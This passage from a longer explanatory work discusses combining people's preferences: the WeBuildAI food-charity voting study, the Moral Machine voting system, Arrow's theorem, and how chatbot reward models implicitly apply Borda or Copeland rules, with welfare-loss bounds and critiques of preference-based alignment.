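*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 24 people: staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the organisations that receive food. Each built a model of their own preferences, except a couple who built one together. The models used eight facts, such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since an organisation's last donation. The researchers had picked these facts from what people mentioned in earlier interviews.

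Each participant first chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule, compared it with the fitted model on 50 new choices, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the fitted model and five picked their own rule.

The way people were asked about their values influenced the answers. One staff member's written rule favoured poor areas, but she gave more weight to travel time when choosing between pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model fitted to her choices over her written rule. The director of a shelter kept his written rule, although it predicted only 76 per cent of his own choices and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case decisions.

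For each new donation, every model ranks the eligible organisations. A voting rule called the Borda count then combines the rankings. If there were ten organisations, for example, a model's first choice would get nine points, its second eight, and its last none. The software shows the twelve organisations with the most points to a dispatcher, who decides where the donation goes.

All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more say than others. Lee and colleagues asked them how to divide the votes and used the average answer. The last column shows each group's share divided by its number of models.

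| Group | Models | Share of the votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Participants gave the staff the most votes because the staff run the service and know it best. Even the donors ranked donors last or tied for last, because their part ends when the food leaves the building. The weights therefore reflect knowledge and responsibility more than what each group stands to lose.

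The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. That is a weak substitute, given how badly non-claimants guessed what benefit claimants wanted. The charity's staff had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the models showed that many did not.

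Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 donations from 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers' actual choices | Models' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

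In the simulation, the models sent food to poorer areas and spread it more evenly than the dispatchers had, without longer drives. Real drives might be longer, because the simulation included only some of the practical constraints that dispatchers had faced. The comparison also doesn't show that the voting caused the improvement. The dispatchers had not intended such an uneven distribution, and it came partly from choosing organisations they had used recently, so a program that followed one dispatcher's considered views might have done almost as well. The researchers compared the voting only with the dispatchers' past choices and a lottery.

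Participants said being consulted made them trust the system more, with one partial exception. A volunteer who cared most about poverty and access to food saw that the staff's models gave these less weight. She still called the algorithm fair, but trusted the charity less.

### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had already tried a similar idea on a much larger scale, using the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas. Their system would decide whom a car should hit only when a crash was unavoidable and the law did not settle the matter. The researchers fitted one model per visitor, 1.3 million in all, with weights on 23 features such as the number of children or whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Running over a million models would take too long in a crash, so they averaged the weights into one model,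 which picks the outcome with the highest score.

Averaging weights can give a different result from counting votes. In a made-up example, one voter's model gives a younger pedestrian 3 points more than an older one, while two other voters' models give the younger one 1 point less. The average is (3 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33, so the car spares the younger pedestrian although two of the three voters would not. In the food charity's system, each model produces a ranking, so scoring one option far above another gives a model no extra influence. A large gap may not reflect strong feelings anyway, because people who answer more consistently also get larger weights.

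Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a Borda count across the voters' separate models. The two agreed on 98.2 per cent of choices between two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of choices among ten, so averaging lost little information. The separate models may still have been inaccurate, since each voter had answered only about 14 dilemmas. In a simulation with 20 features, even 30 answers per voter produced the correct winner only 75 per cent of the time.

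The voters had also not been told that they were voting. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad said that the Moral Machine was originally meant only to describe people's preferences, yet he and two other Moral Machine researchers helped build the voting system. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the voters may have been poorly informed or answered hastily, and point to the food charity as a case where voters knew the subject and answered carefully.

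### Three voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Even with a perfect model of what each person wants, someone still has to decide how to combine their preferences. Suppose 100 patients rank three settings for the X-ray program. Setting A has a low threshold, which misses the fewest cases but causes the most wasted journeys. Setting C has a high threshold, and setting B is in between.

- 45 patients prefer A to B and B to C.
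- 35 patients prefer B to C and C to A.
- 20 patients prefer C to B and B to A.

| Rule | What it counts | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First choices | 45 | 35 | 20 | A |
| Borda count | 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second, 0 for a third | 90 | 135 | 75 | B |
| Copeland rule | Head-to-head votes won | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |

B beats A by 55 votes to 45 and beats C by 80 to 20. An option that wins every head-to-head vote is called a Condorcet winner. A gets the most first choices but loses to both of the others. A clinic that asked patients only for their favourite setting would adopt A without learning that 55 of them rank it last.

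All three rules can handle the never-switchers who made an average value of life impossible to calculate in Ghana and Kenya, because someone who refuses every trade still casts one ballot. But none of the rules reflects how much anyone cares.

Kenneth Arrow, who later helped lead the NOAA panel on contingent valuation, proved in 1951 that every such rule has some flaw. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

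- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition. In the example, it puts A ahead of C by 90 points to 75. Suppose a fault in setting B makes every patient rank it last. Nobody has changed their mind about A and C, but C now leads by 155 to 145. Head-to-head voting avoids this problem but breaks the first condition. If a third of patients prefer A to B to C, a third B to C to A, and a third C to A to B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The group's preferences form a cycle, although each patient's are consistent.

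The theorem does not show that all rules are equally bad or that a fair choice is impossible. With only two options, a majority vote meets every condition. Circles can't arise if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Thresholds may well be like this. If so, the favourite of the middle patient, here B, wins every head-to-head vote.

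Arrow's conditions also leave out how much each person would gain or lose. A planner who could compare those amounts could choose the option with the highest average benefit, but measuring them is hard. Willingness to pay, for example, depends on income, so some economists apply equity weights to it.

### The voting rule inside chatbot training

Chatbot developers often combine people's preferences without deliberately choosing a voting rule. Their reward models score answers using the logit formula, which treats raters as if they had the same preferences and differed only by chance.

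Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ for reasons that aren't in the reward model's data, such as their income, the model ranks answers by Borda count. They define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives. This is the same rule as before in a different form. In the clinic example, 55 per cent of patients prefer B to A and 80 per cent prefer B to C. The average is 67.5 per cent, which equals B's 135 points out of a possible 200.

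*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that when the model fits the data as well as possible, an answer with a higher real average win rate must have a higher score. This is because each answer's predicted average win rate then equals its real one, and raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger to minorities with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students. Training on their ratings teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms students who need the grant to afford college.

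Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving out the grant benefits 80 per cent of users by 1 unit each and costs the other 20 per cent 50 units each. The average effect is a large loss:

(0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 50) = −9.2

But 80 per cent of raters prefer the answer without the grant, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.39. The difference would still be 1.39 even if the poorer students lost 5,000 units each.

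Later training can exaggerate the majority's preference, because a setting chosen by the developer controls how strongly the chatbot favours high-scoring answers. Under Halpern and colleagues' formula, if the two answers start out equally likely and the setting is 1, the chatbot leaves out the grant four times as often as it mentions it, matching the raters' 80–20 split. If the setting is 5, it leaves out the grant 4⁵ = 1,024 times as often as it mentions it, so it almost never gives the answer that a fifth of users preferred.

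A Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which protects minorities with strong objections but can also make answers bland. Near-copies of an answer can easily distort the count. Suppose 60 raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 40 prefer B. If the chatbot also produces a slightly worse paraphrase of B, the 60 rank it last and the 40 rank it second. With two points for each first place and one for each second, B now beats A by 140 points to 120, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many such near-copies.

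Raters can also gain by lying. Suppose everyone honestly ranks the third answer last. A then wins by 160 points to 140. If the 40 who prefer B falsely rank A last instead, A drops to 120 points and B wins. Lee and colleagues think this tactic would be virtually impossible in their food system, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. The argument is weaker for chatbots, since an organised group of raters might recognise a political question and know which answer it wanted to promote.

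The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such models can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before training, so a preference shared by 51 per cent of raters counts as much as one shared by 99 per cent. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule.

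### How much welfare the training can lose

In 2025, Gölz and colleagues calculated how far training on comparisons can fall short of the highest possible average welfare (summarised by Halpern and colleagues). They measure each person's benefit from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose by the logit formula, with V equal to the benefit multiplied by a number, η. The higher η is, the more reliably people pick the answer that benefits them more. When η is 20, someone who would benefit by 0.1 more from one answer than the other picks it 88 per cent of the time. The shortfall, called distortion, is the highest possible average welfare divided by the average welfare that training achieves, in the worst case.

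For large η, standard training has a distortion of at least about η if the developer doesn't limit how far training can change the model. No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. With η at 20, standard training could deliver about a twentieth of the best possible welfare or less, while the best method would guarantee about a tenth. These are mathematical worst cases, not measurements of real chatbots, and typical losses could be much smaller.

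Some loss is unavoidable because a single comparison doesn't measure how much a rater cares. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or each half may care intensely about its choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to distinguish these cases. Developers could therefore learn more by recording which comparisons came from the same person, as economists do when they ask each respondent several linked questions.

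### Other rules, several models or unequal votes

Nash learning, the method that achieves the η/2 guarantee, trains a model whose answers would win at least half of all comparisons against those of any rival model, rather than giving each answer a score. When preferences go round in a circle, as with the three groups of patients above, the model gives each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats all the others head to head, the model always gives that one. It would still leave out the Pell Grant, because 80 per cent of users prefer answers that don't mention it. Nash learning gives a better guarantee for average welfare in the worst case, but it doesn't protect an outvoted minority.

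Another rule multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone 2 units with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2 units per person, but multiplying the benefits of one person from each half gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the first answer and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second. This rule favours people who would otherwise get little, but it requires knowing how much each person benefits.

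Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that raters may disagree for reasons not included in the model's input. In their experiment, some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict without being given the raters' criteria. Someone still has to decide how to handle such disagreements.

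Developers could also train a separate model for each group of people with similar preferences. A chatbot could then show more than one answer or use the model that best matches the user. This would solve the Pell Grant problem, since a poorer student could get advice that a richer one doesn't want. Halpern and colleagues note the risk that personalised models will reinforce what people already think. Separate models also don't help when people must share one outcome. A box of food can go to only one pantry, and a patient who prefers a high threshold may infect relatives who would have preferred a low one.

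For shared decisions, designers could give more weight to the votes of people with the most at stake. In the Pell Grant example, poorer students would win if each of their votes counted more than four times as much as a richer student's. For the welfare program that claimants opposed and the wider public narrowly favoured, giving each claimant's answer more than twice the weight of other people's would have lowered the average below 50.

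Someone has to set those weights, and every group has a reason to exaggerate its stake. The food charity's participants largely agreed on the weights, and the donors' willingness to rank themselves last makes the result more credible. But a group that takes no part can't argue for its own weight, and the charity's clients received none. Requiring majority support within each affected group avoids the need for exact weights, but it lets one group block a change that would greatly help another.

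### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

Some critics think preferences are the wrong starting point. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences leave out the reasons behind them, and that people may hold values they can't rank on a single scale. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, which everyone concerned would negotiate and agree on.

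*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never defined values and relied on preferences instead. The team searched for work that cited four influential AI alignment papers, at least three of which were about training from human feedback, so the sample may exaggerate how much the whole field depends on preferences.

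One problem is that a preference can reflect something a person doesn't value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts their career before their relationships, a choice that looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Economists reply that preferences can be corrected before they are combined, for instance by ignoring choices people make while addicted or misinformed. Edelman and colleagues answer that deciding what counts as addiction or full information requires a view about what is good for people. They are right, but their own approach requires such a view too, because it has to separate real values from passing tastes.

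Preferences can also adapt to hardship. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people who have long been deprived may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. A patient who has always waited weeks for a diagnosis might accept a program that misses many cases. Designers should consider this, but guessing how to correct for it is risky. Poor households in Ghana and Kenya gave saving a child's life more weight, relative to income, than GiveWell's staff had, so hardship had not simply made them ask for little. Telling patients what a better program could achieve and then asking again would be more respectful than overruling them.

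That approach also helps with uninformed preferences. At the food charity, one volunteer noticed that they had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. After writing their own rules, thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models. Many participants had examined and revised their first reactions before the models voted.

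Asking people why they made a choice can reveal values that the choice alone doesn't show. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who preferred the longer of two replies to a message full of nonsense words. This might suggest a taste for detail, but the rater explained that the shorter reply sounded dismissive. The researchers wrote principles for a chatbot from such explanations and from people's general statements about how AI should behave. People preferred these principles to ones that a language model had inferred from choices alone. The comparison can't show how much the reasons contributed, because the general statements covered subjects, such as safety, that rarely came up in the choices. It also relied on asking people which set of principles they preferred.

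People's answers are also limited by the options they are given. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* examines algorithms that assign pupils to schools and argues that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice. A family that ranks five poor schools has no way to ask for a better one. The paper treats preferences as a useful signal but calls for more expressive ways for people to take part.

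Replacing preferences with agreed standards would still require combining people's views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone concerned to negotiate these standards, but people may disagree about them, and those who would lose less by walking away have more power in a negotiation. Still, people may agree more readily on a standard than on individual cases. For example, large majorities wanted self-driving cars to ignore gender and social status.

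Patients at the X-ray clinic might all accept that the program should never refer someone less often because they can't afford the bus. The clinic could then rule out designs that violate this standard without holding a vote. But it would still need some way to combine the patients' answers when deciding whether to accept fifteen or twenty wasted journeys for each extra case found.
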